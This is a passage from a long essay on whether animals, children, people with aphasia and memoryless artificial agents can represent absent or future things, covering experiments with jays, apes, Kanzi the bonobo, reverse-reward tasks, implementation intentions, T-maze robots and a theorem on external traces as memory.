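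Some later experiments make a learned liking for the tool a less plausible explanation. Mathias and Helena Osvath let chimpanzees and orangutans choose an object before going to another room, where a tool would get them a reward. The apes sometimes chose the tool over an immediate reward, and they picked suitable tools they had never seen before. They can't have learned to like a new tool by using it, but they may have liked it because it resembled a familiar one.

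An experiment with New Caledonian crows addresses the critics' objection more directly. Boyle and Brown report that the crows chose the right tool for a coming task over food they could eat immediately, and over tools they had associated more strongly with reward in the past. An animal that chooses by past reward should have picked the tools with the stronger association. The researchers, led by Markus Boeckle, had registered their plan in advance, so they could not pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

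Ravens are a useful comparison because they hide food but don't normally use tools or trade. In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported that ravens could save a tool for later use, or a token to exchange for a reward, with delays of up to 17 hours. Zentall thinks the results with jays, apes and ravens contradict the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. But the ravens had to learn what the tool and the token were for, so the objection about training applies to them too. Also, a bird that gives up a small treat for a tool that will get it a bigger one may want the bigger treat now, in which case it isn't acting for a need it doesn't yet have.

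Apes also do badly when they have to prepare for the details of a task. Juliane Bräuer and Josep Call let apes make tools for a later task that required at least eight, and on average they made fewer than two. According to Musgrave and colleagues, critics think this suggests that apes are not sensitive to the specific conditions they will face. That may be right, but an ape could also foresee the task and misjudge how many tools it would need. The result is therefore better evidence about how detailed apes' expectations are than about whether they have any.

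### Tools that chimpanzees bring to termite nests

Like the creature in the termite example, wild chimpanzees carry tools to termite nests. Musgrave and colleagues reviewed about 25 hours of video from nests in the Goualougo Triangle, in the Republic of Congo, where chimpanzees fish for termites with soft plant stems. At underground nests, they first have to make a tunnel with a strong stick. At mounds, they may open a hole with any twig within reach.

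Adult chimpanzees arrived with 120 of the 143 fishing probes they used, but only 4 of 21 puncturing sticks and none of 16 perforating twigs. This difference makes sense because fishing probes are fragile and the chimpanzees make nearly all of them from one or two preferred plants, while puncturing sticks last for weeks or months, so there is often one already at the nest. For perforating, almost any twig will open a hole.

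So the chimpanzees mostly brought the tools they would otherwise have had to fetch. A general habit of carrying sticks would not produce this pattern, but a separate habit for each tool might, especially since the young seem to acquire the behaviour gradually. Juveniles arrived with 28 of their 46 probes, and infants with none of their three. The preferred plants also grow only about six metres from a nest on average. Musgrave and colleagues expected the chimpanzees to be planning for present hunger, so these observations don't bear much on the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis.

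These experiments do bear on whether an animal can be directed at something out of sight. Chimpanzees in the Taï forest are an even better case. They crack nuts on fixed anvils and have to choose a hammer to carry there. They prefer heavy hammers when the anvil is near and lighter ones when it is far, even if they can't see it. It is hard to explain how the distance to an unseen anvil could affect the choice unless something in the chimpanzee stands in for the anvil's location.

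### Preparing for two possible outcomes

People can prepare for several futures when they don't know which will happen. Jonathan Redshaw and Suddendorf devised a simple test of this. An experimenter drops a reward into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, and it falls out of one of two openings. Four-year-old children cover both openings from the first trial onward, while two-year-olds usually cover only one.

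Hope, Dittakul and colleagues (2025), in *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?*, gave this test to 12 elephants in Thailand. An elephant could cover one opening with the tip of its trunk and get the food half the time, or curl its trunk under both. Eight elephants covered both openings at least once, but only one, Nammei, did so regularly. She first covered both after 205 trials. In her 192 later trials alone at the tube, she covered both openings 89 times and got the food 118 times (61.5%).

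Hope and colleagues found no compelling evidence of planning. They think Nammei most likely learned by trial and error that a certain trunk position worked. She already tended to curl her trunk, and standing on the other side of the tube may have put the curl in the right place by accident.

However, the other elephants' failure is hard to interpret. Curling the trunk under both openings is awkward, and even Nammei caught only 20 of the 42 pieces that fell into the curl. The reward was a few extra bits of apple, and an elephant can eat 250 kilograms of food a day. Three-year-old children give another reason for caution. They often cover only one opening, but after seeing both strategies they covered both about as often as four-year-olds, so they may have understood the problem without thinking of the solution.

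Results with apes have also become more mixed. Redshaw and Suddendorf tested three chimpanzees and five orangutans, and none covered both openings on the first trial. In unpublished work that Hope and colleagues describe, 4 of 21 chimpanzees did, and three chimpanzees covered both on 18 trials in a row.

Jan Engelmann and his colleagues used a better control. Their chimpanzees had to steady trays of food to stop a falling rock from tipping the food towards a human competitor. The chimpanzees steadied both trays more often when the rock went into a forked tube than when it went into a straight one. The action was the same in both conditions, so its awkwardness can't explain the difference. However, Redshaw and Suddendorf dispute the study's interpretation.

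All of these tests concern the next few seconds, and the animal can see the apparatus and wants the food now. They can show whether an animal considers more than one possibility, but an animal could pass them without ever thinking about tomorrow.

### Separating an expected future from a learned preference

Judging by the critics' explanations, a convincing experiment would need to meet three conditions. The animal should face the choice for the first time, so that it can't repeat something that worked before. The option that has been rewarded more in the past should be the wrong one, as it was for the crows. And the right choice should depend on a fact about the future that the animal can learn shortly before choosing.

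One way to test whether jays prepare for the future is to teach them that a coloured light in the evening shows which of two rooms they will spend the next morning in. Half the birds never get breakfast in either room, while the rest always get it in both. Then, one evening, the experimenters turn on the light and let the birds hide food for the first time.

A jay that expects to be hungry in a particular room should hide food there. A jay that compensates for past shortages should treat the two rooms alike, because both have the same history of shortages. If the light merely draws attention to one room, the birds that always get breakfast should favour that room too. If only the hungry group favours it, a learned preference for a room or an action would be a poor explanation. Because the light is a cue, this result would show that a jay can represent tomorrow when prompted, but not that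 jays think about tomorrow unprompted. To test the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis too, the experimenter would have to feed the birds well that evening.

In a 1998 experiment by Clayton and Anthony Dickinson, scrub-jays learned that wax worms, which they prefer, go bad, while peanuts don't. The birds looked for worms four hours after hiding them, but much less after 124 hours. Boyle and Brown add that jays adjust their search when they discover that other food of the same kind has decayed at an unexpected rate. The birds learn this after hiding the food, so a fixed attraction to each hiding place can't explain the change. They seem to represent the present condition of food they can't see.

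Even a perfect result with the light would not settle whether the animal *imagines* a future morning or just knows that there will be no food. Boyle and Brown point out that imagining would be hard to show. The distinction matters to memory researchers, who want to know whether animals relive the past and pre-live the future. It matters less here, since either state would represent something absent.

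### A bonobo and a cup of pretend juice

*Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language-trained bonobo* (Bastos and Krupenye, 2026) concerns a pretend drink, which, unlike tomorrow's breakfast, never exists. Kanzi communicated with printed symbols and understood some spoken English, so the researchers could ask him questions.

Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend* (2026) describes the procedure. In training, Kanzi saw a bottle of juice and an empty bottle and pointed to the juice 18 times out of 18. In the test, an experimenter set out two empty, transparent cups, pretended to fill both from an empty jug, and then pretended to pour one back. When asked where the juice was, Kanzi pointed to the cup that should still have had some in 34 of 50 trials. He got no reward or feedback, so he could not learn the answer during the test. Guessing would produce a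 score this high less than once in a hundred sets of 50 trials.

To check whether Kanzi thought there was real juice in the cup, the researchers offered him a cup of real juice and an empty one that they had pretended to fill. He chose the real juice in 14 of 18 trials, so he could apparently tell the difference. In a third experiment, with an imaginary grape and two jars, he chose the right jar in 68.9% of trials.

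Bastos and Krupenye see this as evidence of *secondary representation*, the ability to keep in mind a possibility separate from what one believes is real. Engelmann, who was not involved, also thinks the results support this, according to Tomorrow's World Today's *New Study Shows Humans Aren't the Only Species Capable of Imagination*.

Other psychologists are more cautious. In The Independent's article *Do apes have imagination?*, Michael Tomasello said that picturing juice going into a cup is different from keeping up the pretence that it is real. He would want to see Kanzi pretend to pour something himself. Paul Harris similarly told Live Science that two-year-olds regularly invent pretend actions, such as drinking from an empty cup, whereas Kanzi only followed someone else's.

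Tomasello and Harris mainly ask whether Kanzi *pretended*, but picturing the juice would be enough to show that an ape can represent something absent. A more serious worry is that he may not have needed to picture it. A cup that someone has just tipped out is usually empty, and Kanzi must have seen this many times with real drinks. If he avoided whichever cup the experimenter had tipped last, he would have done well without tracking any imaginary juice. A test in which the experimenter tips both cups but pretends to refill one would help rule this out.

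Even on the favourable reading, in which Kanzi represented juice that did not exist, he did so in response to a pouring gesture he had seen seconds earlier. By Gärdenfors's standard, the representation was cued, not detached. The same is true of his representations in *Mental representation of the locations and identities of multiple hidden agents*, a study in which he kept track of at least two people or objects that had gone out of sight, even when they moved while hidden.

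Kanzi was also the only subject, and he died in March 2025, so nobody can repeat the test with him. He had used symbols every day for four decades. According to *Conspecific alarm calls, but not food-associated calls*, he learned them through ordinary interactions with his caregivers rather than formal conditioning, and they included abstract words such as "good" as well as names of things like bananas. He also grew up among people, who may have pretended in front of him long before the test.

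It is unclear what Kanzi's training contributed. It may only have allowed him to understand the question, in which case other apes could have the same ability but be unable to show it. Or it may also have taught him to think about things that aren't there. There are reports of wild chimpanzees holding sticks as if they were babies, which would favour the first possibility, but nobody knows what those chimpanzees took the sticks to be. Mongabay's *A bonobo named Kanzi could play pretend, challenging ideas about animal imaginations* (2026) reports that researchers hope to test apes without Kanzi's upbringing and language training. They will need a version of the game that apes can follow without understanding English.

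## Experiments on what symbols add to self-control and planning

Kanzi had used symbols for four decades, so the experiments with pretend juice can't show how much of his ability came from using symbols. A more direct test would give the same animal the same problem twice, once with symbols and once without. One such problem came from a failed study of deception in chimpanzees.

### Pointing at less to get more

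Boysen and Berntson (1995), in *Responses to quantity*, tested two chimpanzees with two dishes of sweets. One chimpanzee, the selector, pointed at a dish. The experimenter gave those sweets to the other chimpanzee and the sweets in the remaining dish to the selector, so the selector did best by pointing at the smaller pile. They reported that neither chimpanzee could do this consistently. The procedure is now called the *reverse-reward task*.

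The researchers had expected the task to be easy. Boysen and Hallberg, in *Primate Numerical Competence*, describe how they raised the stakes from one sweet against two to one against six, but the selector still pointed at the larger pile almost every time. Its partner had 24 sessions of watching these mistakes and eating the proceeds, and did no better when the two swapped roles. The results visibly distressed the selector, according to Evans, Perdue and colleagues (2012), in *How Is Chimpanzee Self-Control Influenced by Social Setting?*

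In *Quantity-based interference and symbolic representations in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, Boysen, Berntson and colleagues (1996) found the same problem in five chimpanzees that worked without a partner, so competition between the animals was not the cause. Over 20 sessions of 16 trials, the chimpanzees pointed at the smaller pile 26% to 31% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

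These chimpanzees already knew which numeral went with which amount. When numerals replaced the sweets, they chose the smaller numeral from the first trial and so earned the larger reward. When the sweets came back, their scores fell below chance again. The sudden change suggests that they had learned the rule during the sessions with sweets but couldn't follow it while choosing between piles of food.

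This explanation assumes that the numerals meant amounts to them, and one of the chimpanzees, Sheba, provides good evidence that they did. In an earlier test, she visited three hiding places, some of which held oranges, and then went to a platform from which she couldn't see them. There she picked the numeral for the total. She did better than chance from the start, and could also do it when the researchers hid numerals instead of oranges. So Sheba could add up amounts that were out of sight. (She may have done the adding by thinking of numerals, so this doesn't show that an untrained chimpanzee could do it.)

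Boysen and Hallberg describe an experiment that used piles of rocks to test whether anything other than food would help as much as numerals. Two chimpanzees did somewhat better with rocks than with sweets, but the group's improvement was not statistically significant.

### The same task with children

*Less Is More* (2005) adapted the task for preschoolers. A "naughty monkey" puppet got the sweets in whichever tray the child pointed at, and the child got the sweets in the other tray. About 90% of the 101 children in the first experiment said correctly who would get the sweets they pointed at, and the others did so after feedback. Yet the youngest three-year-olds pointed at the smaller pile in only 49% of trials, compared with 78% for children of about four and a half. Evidently, the youngest children could state the rule but still had trouble controlling where they pointed.

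In the second experiment, 128 three-year-olds played with either sweets or something that stood for them. Some learned that a drawing of an elephant meant many sweets and a drawing of a mouse meant few. The table shows how often the children, and the chimpanzees in Boysen and colleagues' experiments, chose the smaller amount.

| What they chose between | Chimpanzees | Three-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
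| Sweets | 35% | 49% |
| Rocks | 45% | 57% |
| Dots (40 or 100) | not tested | 61% |
| Numerals | 66% | not tested |
| Drawings of a mouse and an elephant | not tested | 69% |

The children's scores rose as the stand-ins became less like piles of sweets, although only the scores with drawings differed significantly from those with sweets. The drawings are close to conventional signs, since the children had to learn what they meant in the game, but an elephant's size makes its meaning easy to remember.

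### Succeeding with food in view

Some animals learn the task without symbols. Vlamings, Uher and Call (2006), in *How the Great Apes Perform on the Reversed Contingency Task*, tested 18 apes from four species, and six of them eventually passed every version, including those with the food in view. Two of the six were chimpanzees. One of them, Sandra, pointed at one raisin rather than four every time in the last ten sessions.

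On other trials, coloured lids covered the raisins, and the apes had learned which amount went with each colour. When the choice was between one raisin and four, the apes began choosing the smaller amount with the raisins in view before they did so with the lids, so they probably did not learn the rule from the lids and then apply it to visible food. The lids did improve their scores in later sessions.

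Monkeys seem to need more help. Vlamings and colleagues describe rhesus macaques that took an average of 1,087 trials to learn the task. Some Japanese macaques learned it only after the researchers stopped giving them anything for choosing the larger amount, and cotton-top tamarins kept choosing the larger amount even then.

Lemurs can learn the rule in a general form. *Brown Lemurs Can Master the Qualitative Version of the Reverse-Reward Contingency* (Glady, Genty and Roeder, 2012) reports an experiment in which four lemurs chose between a food they liked and one they liked less, such as a raisin and a piece of carrot, and received the one they had not reached for. Two of the four learned to reach for the less attractive food within 650 trials. With new pairs of foods, these two did so 79% and 71% of the time. They also did better than chance when choosing between smaller and larger numbers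 of raisins. They could not have done this if they had learned only to reach for carrots.

It is less clear how long animals retain such a rule. After an eight-month break, squirrel monkeys that had learned the task were reliably choosing the smaller amount again within two sessions. Sugimoto, Anderson and Kuroshima (2026) tested retention over a much longer gap in *Retesting reverse-reward performance in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus apella) after 16 years*. Two of their monkeys, Heiji and Kiki, had once reached for the less attractive food 63% of the time, but now did so only about 22% of the time. Both were in their late twenties, so they might have either forgotten the rule or remembered it but lost the ability to hold back. Another monkey, Zinnia, improved from 37.5% to 66.5% between the ages of 6 and 23.

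Heiji's decline is particularly hard to interpret because he had come to prefer monkey pellets to apple. If he remembered only to reach for the pellet, the researchers would have counted this as a mistake. The study also can't show whether symbols would have helped the monkeys retain the rule, since none of them had any.

Chimpanzees can also wait for food without using symbols. In a test that Evans and colleagues describe, a machine dispenses one sweet after another until the chimpanzee starts eating. Some chimpanzees have waited nearly 20 minutes, and playing with toys helps them wait. A chimpanzee that uses a toy to take its mind off sweets seems to have some control over its attention without instituted signs, which Condillac thought were necessary for such control.

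### Symbolic distancing

The usual explanation for the effect of numerals is *symbolic distancing*, the idea that a symbol conveys information about a reward without the temptation of seeing the reward itself. A chimpanzee can see from a pile of sweets how many there are, but the sight also makes it want to reach for them.

In the psychologist Walter Mischel's experiments on waiting, children waited longer for marshmallows when he suggested they imagine them as fluffy clouds than when he suggested they imagine the taste. A cloud is not a conventional sign for a marshmallow, so conventional signs are not the only way to gain distance from a reward. *How Abstract (Non-embodied) Linguistic Representations Augment Cognitive Control* (Kompa and Mueller, 2020) suggests that labels create this distance by activating abstract representations, which leave out the arousing details of the food.

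However, one result counts against the simplest version of this explanation, that the sight of sweets is enough to cause the problem. In *Overcoming response bias using symbolic representations of number by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, Boysen, Mukobi and Berntson (1999) had chimpanzees choose between a numeral and a pile of sweets. If the explanation were right, the chimpanzees should have kept pointing at the sweets, but they did about as well as with two numerals. Boysen and colleagues think that having to interpret even one numeral may encourage a different way of judging amounts. It is also possible that the problem arises mainly when one pile is visibly bigger than the other, which would help explain why rocks made so little difference.

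Symbols can also become attractive in themselves. The coloured lids in Vlamings and colleagues' study made no overall difference in the first ten sessions. The apes had learned the colours by repeatedly choosing the lid that stood for the most raisins, and the researchers suspect that this habit took time to overcome. Boysen's chimpanzees, by contrast, had learned numerals by matching them to amounts, so the correct answer could be a small or a large numeral.

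Haseltine and Beran (2024), in *Maze runners*, found a similar effect in four rhesus macaques. The monkeys steered a cursor through a maze on a screen, and each numeral they touched earned them that number of food pellets. They usually chose the path that earned more pellets, even when each path had two numerals. But a single large numeral sometimes tempted them away from a pair with a higher total, such as a 5 over two 3s. Someone who has often been rewarded for choosing large numerals may find them tempting too. So whether a symbol creates distance from a reward seems to depend partly on what its user has learned to do with it.

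### When symbols make animals less patient

Kompa and Mueller also discuss studies in which symbols reduced self-control. When primates and children chose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, they chose the immediate reward more often if symbols replaced the food.

They reconcile these results by suggesting that tests with real food overestimate patience. In the reverse-reward task, an animal drawn to the larger pile chooses wrongly. In the delay task, the larger pile comes later, so an animal that impulsively reaches for more food looks patient. Symbols weaken the impulse, so the choice depends more on how much the animal minds waiting.

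Kompa and Mueller's explanation is plausible, but it needs an independent test. Recalling what a symbol is worth also takes effort, and an animal busy doing this may pay less attention to the later reward. To separate the two explanations, researchers could first measure how strongly each animal is drawn to the larger pile in the reverse-reward task. If Kompa and Mueller are right, patience should drop most in the animals with the strongest bias when symbols replace food. If effort is the cause, it should drop most in the animals that find the symbols hardest to learn.

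### Talking oneself through a new task

To study how healthy adults use inner speech, researchers have them repeat an irrelevant word while doing another task. This method, called *articulatory suppression*, makes it hard for people to talk to themselves. Kompa and Mueller report that it slows adults down when they have to switch between tasks.

When children sort cards showing red and green boats and cows, first by shape and then by colour, the old rule similarly tends to interfere with the new one. Verbal self-instruction helps them switch. In some studies, merely labelling the cards helped three-year-olds, but other studies did not replicate this.

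In one study that Kompa and Mueller cite, articulatory suppression interfered with a new task while people were first learning it, but not later. Kompa and Mueller take this to suggest that language supports the control system but isn't an essential part of it. People can use words to set up an unfamiliar task and no longer need them once they have practised it.

These tasks last only minutes, and the cards are in view. To pursue a purpose over days, a person has to connect what they decide now with a future situation.

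### If-then plans

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer calls a plan of the form "If situation X arises, I will do Y" an *implementation intention*. The goal "I will exercise more" becomes one when it specifies an occasion and an action, as in "If I have finished work on Monday, I will go straight to the pool." In an experiment by Gollwitzer and Veronika Brandstätter, students agreed to write a report about how they spent Christmas Eve. Those who also specified when and where they would write it were more than twice as likely to finish on time.

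In 2006, Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans and found an average effect on achieving goals of $d = 0.65$. This measure is the difference between the average scores of people with and without the plans, divided by the standard deviation $s$:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{plan}} - \bar{x}_{\text{no plan}}}{s}$$

If the scores follow a normal distribution, an effect of 0.65 means the average person with a plan does better than about 74% of people without one. A larger meta-analysis by Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer in 2024 covered 642 tests and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66 for different kinds of outcome. An effect of 0.27 means the average person with a plan does better than about 61% of people without one. The effects were larger when people put their plans in if-then form, rehearsed them and were highly motivated to achieve the goal.

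According to Gollwitzer, the plan works because it makes the chosen situation easier to notice and the response more automatic. The swimmer doesn't have to think about their health on Monday evening or decide again whether to go, because finishing work prompts them to set off. They have used words to make a later cue trigger an action that serves a long-term purpose. When the cue comes, they behave rather like a purely responsive agent, except that they changed their own policy in advance and had to remember the change.

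This is the kind of plan that Schlosser thought might be only a disposition. It could help the woman who is saving for a holiday if she decided in January to respond to any expensive invitation from a friend by suggesting a free evening instead. But it wouldn't help if her bank closed, because she hadn't planned for that. She would then need something more like Bratman's intentions, which guide people in finding new means.

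The meta-analyses don't show that such plans require words, because the people in the comparison groups could speak too, and usually had the same goal. Animals also learn to respond to cues, but they normally need to experience the cue and its consequences, often many times, whereas a person can set up the link in one sentence, for a situation they have never been in. A creature without words might still be able to form such a link in advance by picturing the situation and the action together.

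### When people lose language

*Aphasia* is a loss of language caused by brain damage, often from a stroke. People with the most severe cases can hardly speak or understand language. If thinking about absent things depended on inner speech, these people should be largely unable to do it.

Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argue against this kind of dependence on language in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024). They point out that some people with severe aphasia can still reason, do arithmetic and work out what others are thinking. Brain imaging also supports their conclusion, because the areas that respond strongly to language respond little when healthy people solve arithmetic or logical problems.

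Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal studied a man whose aphasia had severely impaired his grammar. He did well on tests of causal reasoning and of understanding that other people can have false beliefs. In a later study, Varley and her colleagues tested three men who had trouble working out who did what to whom in a simple sentence. They could still do written arithmetic, including problems with brackets and subtractions in which the order of the numbers mattered. But they were using numerals, so they had not lost all conventional symbols.

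Kompa and Mueller report that people with aphasia tend to be somewhat impaired on tests of mental flexibility and inhibition. Losing inner speech might explain this, but so might damage to nearby brain areas that control attention. Either way, the average result is compatible with Fedorenko and her colleagues' argument, because one person who reasons well without language is enough to show that adults don't always need it for reasoning, even if most would reason better with it.

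The evidence on long-term purposes is weaker. In tests of reasoning and arithmetic, the problem is usually in front of the person, and they solve it within minutes. People with severe aphasia can find their way around, which involves places they can't yet see, but a familiar route may provide many reminders. In a better test, an experimenter would demonstrate a task for the person to do the next day, such as bringing a particular tool to a room where a locked box will be. The experimenter would then see whether they brought the tool without a reminder, and whether they found a substitute if it was missing.

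### Acquiring an ability and exercising it

Even a perfect result on this test would not show whether people need language to learn to plan. Most adults with aphasia spoke for decades before their stroke, so testing them can show which abilities can be exercised without language, but not whether people needed language to acquire those abilities. The chimpanzees in the reverse-reward task, by contrast, seem to have learned the rule without using numerals but needed numerals to follow it.

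Researchers can find out what people need language to acquire by studying those who never learned one. Some deaf people grow up without access to a sign language and communicate through gestures they have invented, known as *homesign*. In 2011, Elizabet Spaepen and her colleagues published a study of homesigners in Nicaragua who had jobs and used money. The homesigners could match small sets of objects exactly, but with more than three objects their answers were often only approximate.

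This suggests that people need a counting system to acquire exact ideas of larger numbers, as Condillac thought, although he put the limit at six. Varley's three men had acquired such a system before their strokes, and could still calculate after losing much of their language. The homesigners' difficulty with exact numbers is no reason to think they couldn't prepare for tomorrow. But someone without a counting system might struggle to keep an appointment exactly thirteen days away, unless they could make a row of thirteen marks and cross one off each morning.

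## What agents without memory can and cannot do

Someone who crosses off a mark each morning can tell from the remaining marks how many days have passed, without having to remember the number, but still has to remember what the marks are for. Purely responsive agents remember nothing, although long training may have shaped their policies, which reinforcement learning researchers call *memoryless*. Proofs and robot experiments show that these agents can do more than one might expect, mostly by using traces outside themselves.

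### A cue and a junction

A memoryless policy is enough when an agent can observe everything relevant to its choice of action. The *state* of an environment is all the information that helps predict what will happen next, given what the agent does. Under *partial observability*, the agent's observation may leave out some of this information, so two different states can look the same. If these states require different actions, a memoryless agent will sometimes choose the wrong one.

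Roboticists often study this with a T-shaped maze. The agent starts at the bottom of the T and passes a light on its left or right. The light's side shows which arm contains a reward. When the agent reaches the junction, it can no longer see the light, and the junction looks the same whichever side the light was on.

Suppose the light is equally likely to be on either side, and let $p$ be the probability that a memoryless agent turns left at the junction. Since $p$ can't depend on where the light was, the agent succeeds with probability

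$$\tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The $p$ cancels out, so the agent does equally well whether it always turns left, tosses a coin or uses other odds. If the light were on the left 70% of the time, the agent could do better by always turning left, but it would still fail whenever the light was on the right.

An agent with one bit of memory can solve the problem every time. The light sets an internal switch to "left" or "right", and the agent turns that way.

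But an agent without memory can still succeed every time. When it sees the light, it can walk towards it and then keep close to the wall on that side. At the junction, it turns towards the side where it senses a nearby wall. The calculation assumed that the junction looks the same wherever the light was, so it doesn't apply to an agent that has followed the wall on the light's side.

Either trace can fail. The switch might reset, or something might push the agent into the middle of the corridor. If the trace disappears with probability $q$ and the agent then guesses, it succeeds with probability

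$$(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}q = 1 - \tfrac{q}{2}.$$

With $q = 0.2$, for example, the agent succeeds 90% of the time. If the trace is reversed instead, so that the agent ends up beside the wrong wall, it turns the wrong way without guessing, and its success rate falls to $1-q$. The same formulas apply to the switch and the wall. In this maze, some effect of the light has to last until the junction, but that effect can be outside the agent.

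### What hidden states cost

An agent in the T-maze makes only one decision. In 1994, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan showed in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* that an agent that can't see the state can lose much more reward when it makes many decisions. Their example works like a machine with two buttons and two hidden settings. In each setting, one button gives a reward of $R$ and switches the machine to the other setting, where only the other button gives that reward. Pressing the wrong button gives a reward of $-R$ and leaves the setting unchanged. The machine looks the same in both settings.

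The table gives the total reward when each later step counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before.

| What the agent does | Total reward | With $R=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the setting and presses the right button | $\frac{R}{1-\gamma}$ | 10 |
| Alternates between the buttons | at worst $-R+\frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}$ | 8 |
| Tosses a coin each time | 0 on average | 0 |
| Always presses the same button | at best $R-\frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}$ | −8 |

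An agent that always presses the same button wins at most once and then loses every time. Tossing a coin is better because it keeps the agent from getting stuck, so chance can help a memoryless agent here, though it couldn't in the T-maze. Alternating is much better than tossing a coin, but the agent has to remember which button it pressed last. These gaps grow without limit as $R$ increases.

Hidden states can also mislead an agent while it is learning. In another of Singh and colleagues' examples, two starting places lead to places that look the same, but only one route reliably leads to a reward. An agent using a simple learning method that values each place by what comes immediately after it will value both starting places equally, however long it practises.

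Michael Littman showed in the same year that even finding the best memoryless policy can be difficult. Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling report his result in *Learning Policies with External Memory*. The problem is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for solving every case would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems that most computer scientists think have none. An agent with 20 possible observations and 4 possible actions already has about a trillion ($4^{20}$) fixed policies to choose from. But NP-hardness is about the worst case, and Peshkin and colleagues note that memoryless policies often do fairly well under partial observability. Williams and Singh point out in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies* that using memory to work out the hidden state takes a lot of computation, which a memoryless policy can avoid.

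In one task studied by Peshkin and colleagues, a cart has to drive to a loading place and then back to where it unloads. In between, it can't tell whether it is loaded, so it doesn't know which way to go. As a compromise, they gave the cart one external bit that it could set, clear and observe. The cart can set the bit when it unloads and clear it when it loads, driving one way while the bit is set and the other way while it is clear. This policy is strictly memoryless because the bit is part of what the cart observes.

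They compare the bit to a string around a finger or a book left by the door. One could equally call it the cart's memory, since nothing else uses it. So whether an agent has memory depends partly on where we draw the boundary around it. An agent that can write down anything, and always has the note in view, can do whatever it could do with the same amount of internal memory. A trail or a wall is more limited, because the agent has to be in the right place to use it.

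### Robots that store a cue in their position

Ziemke and Thieme showed in 2002 that a robot can solve the simple T-maze by following a wall. Carvalho and Nolfi (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*, therefore used a harder maze with two junctions. Their simulated robots drove along a corridor past two green objects, each on the left or the right. The first object showed which way to turn at the first junction, and the second showed which way to turn at the second. With four possible destinations, a robot that kept no trace of the cues would reach the correct one only a quarter of the time on average.

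The simplest robots had no memory, because their neural network connected their sensors directly to their wheels. Carvalho and Nolfi evolved the networks instead of programming a strategy. They started with 20 random networks, made copies with small random changes, and replaced the worst network if a copy did better. They ran this process ten times, for 4,000 generations each time.

The best robot without memory reached the right destination in 71.7% of trials. The best robot with six extra units whose activity depended partly on their own previous activity succeeded in 92.8%. The best robot whose extra units were also connected to one another succeeded in 96.3%. Across all ten runs, however, the three kinds of robot did not differ significantly.

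The memoryless robots stored the cues in their position. When both objects were on the right, the best robot moved to the right side of the corridor. Because the right-hand wall was closer, it turned right at the first junction, which put it in position to turn right again at the second. When the first object was on the right and the second on the left, it moved right and then back towards the middle. It still turned right at the first junction, but ended up on the left side of the next corridor, so it turned left at the second. Its position and direction shortly before the first junction alone predicted its destination with 84% accuracy.

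This kind of storage was not very reliable. When the cues meant "left, then right", the robot went left twice in 46.7% of trials. Noise in its sensors and motors could carry it from one path to another, and it had no other record of where it was supposed to go.

The robots with extra units used their position in the same way, even though they could have stored the cues internally. Carvalho and Nolfi suggest two reasons. An internal instruction to turn left can conflict with the need to avoid the wall on the robot's left. Evolution also favours robots that start preparing for a turn early. If preparation starts earlier and earlier over the generations, it eventually begins when the robot sees the cue, so the robot no longer needs to remember it.

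Carvalho and Nolfi tested whether robots would develop better internal memory if they couldn't use their position, by narrowing the corridors to 29 centimetres for a robot 17 centimetres wide. Most robots of every kind then learned the way to only one destination and succeeded in about a quarter of trials. The memoryless robots did about as badly as the calculation predicts. Most of the others did no better, which shows that having somewhere to store a cue doesn't guarantee that robots will evolve to use it.

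### Learning from a reward that comes later

A memoryless robot can act on an earlier cue if its position still reflects that cue. Learning from a delayed reward seems harder, but *Robots with Self-Developing Brains* (Bovet 2007), a thesis written under the roboticist Rolf Pfeifer, challenges the assumption that the robot must remember what it did to earn the reward.

Bovet's robot had a camera and whiskers. At the junction of its T-maze, the robot could feel a cue on one side or the other, and the reward was at the end of the arm on that side, so it needed no memory to choose the correct arm. But by the time it got the reward, it had stored nothing about which side the cue was on or which way it had turned. It still learned to follow the cue, typically within a few dozen trials.

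It did this with the help of something unrelated to the cue. In one version, a wall on one side of the maze was coloured. If the robot went left on the first trial and found the reward, its network linked the reward to seeing the coloured wall on its right. On the next trial, it turned to bring the wall to its right again, which took it left. Bovet moved the reward and the cue only after every third trial, so the robot turned towards the cue more often than away from it. The network gradually linked feeling the cue on one side with turning to that side, and this link eventually determined which way the robot turned.

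Bovet concludes that the robot can learn from a delayed reward without remembering its earlier decisions. This seems right about decisions within a trial. But experience changed the connections in the network, and those changes carried over to later trials, so over the whole experiment the robot was not purely responsive and had the kind of memory that a habit depends on. The method's success also depended on the environment. In simulations where the side of the reward was chosen at random again after every trial, the robot did little better than one that ignored the cue.

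This is another reason to be cautious about experiments on animals. An animal that learns from a delayed reward might be thinking back to what it did, but it might also be using some regularity in the room that the experimenters thought was irrelevant.

### A theorem about traces

Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, give a mathematical account of how surroundings can replace memory. They define an *artifact* as an observation that guarantees that the agent made some other observation earlier. Their example is a reader who folds the corner of a page to mark her place. When she sees the folded corner, she can be certain that she saw the page unfolded before. In symbols, $o$ is an artifact of a different observation $o'$ if, for some earlier time $t'$,

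$$P(O_{t'} = o' \mid O_t = o) = 1.$$

Their theorem is about how much of the past an agent has to record. Let $H$ be a record of the agent's observations and actions that contains an artifact and the observation it refers to. The *mutual information* $I(X;Y)$ is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The theorem says there is a record $H'$ with one observation fewer that is just as useful for predicting what the agent will observe next:

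$$I(O_{t+1};H) = I(O_{t+1};H').$$

To prove this, Martin and colleagues remove the earlier observation $o'$ from the record. The information in the full record is then the information in the shorter one plus whatever $o'$ adds to it:

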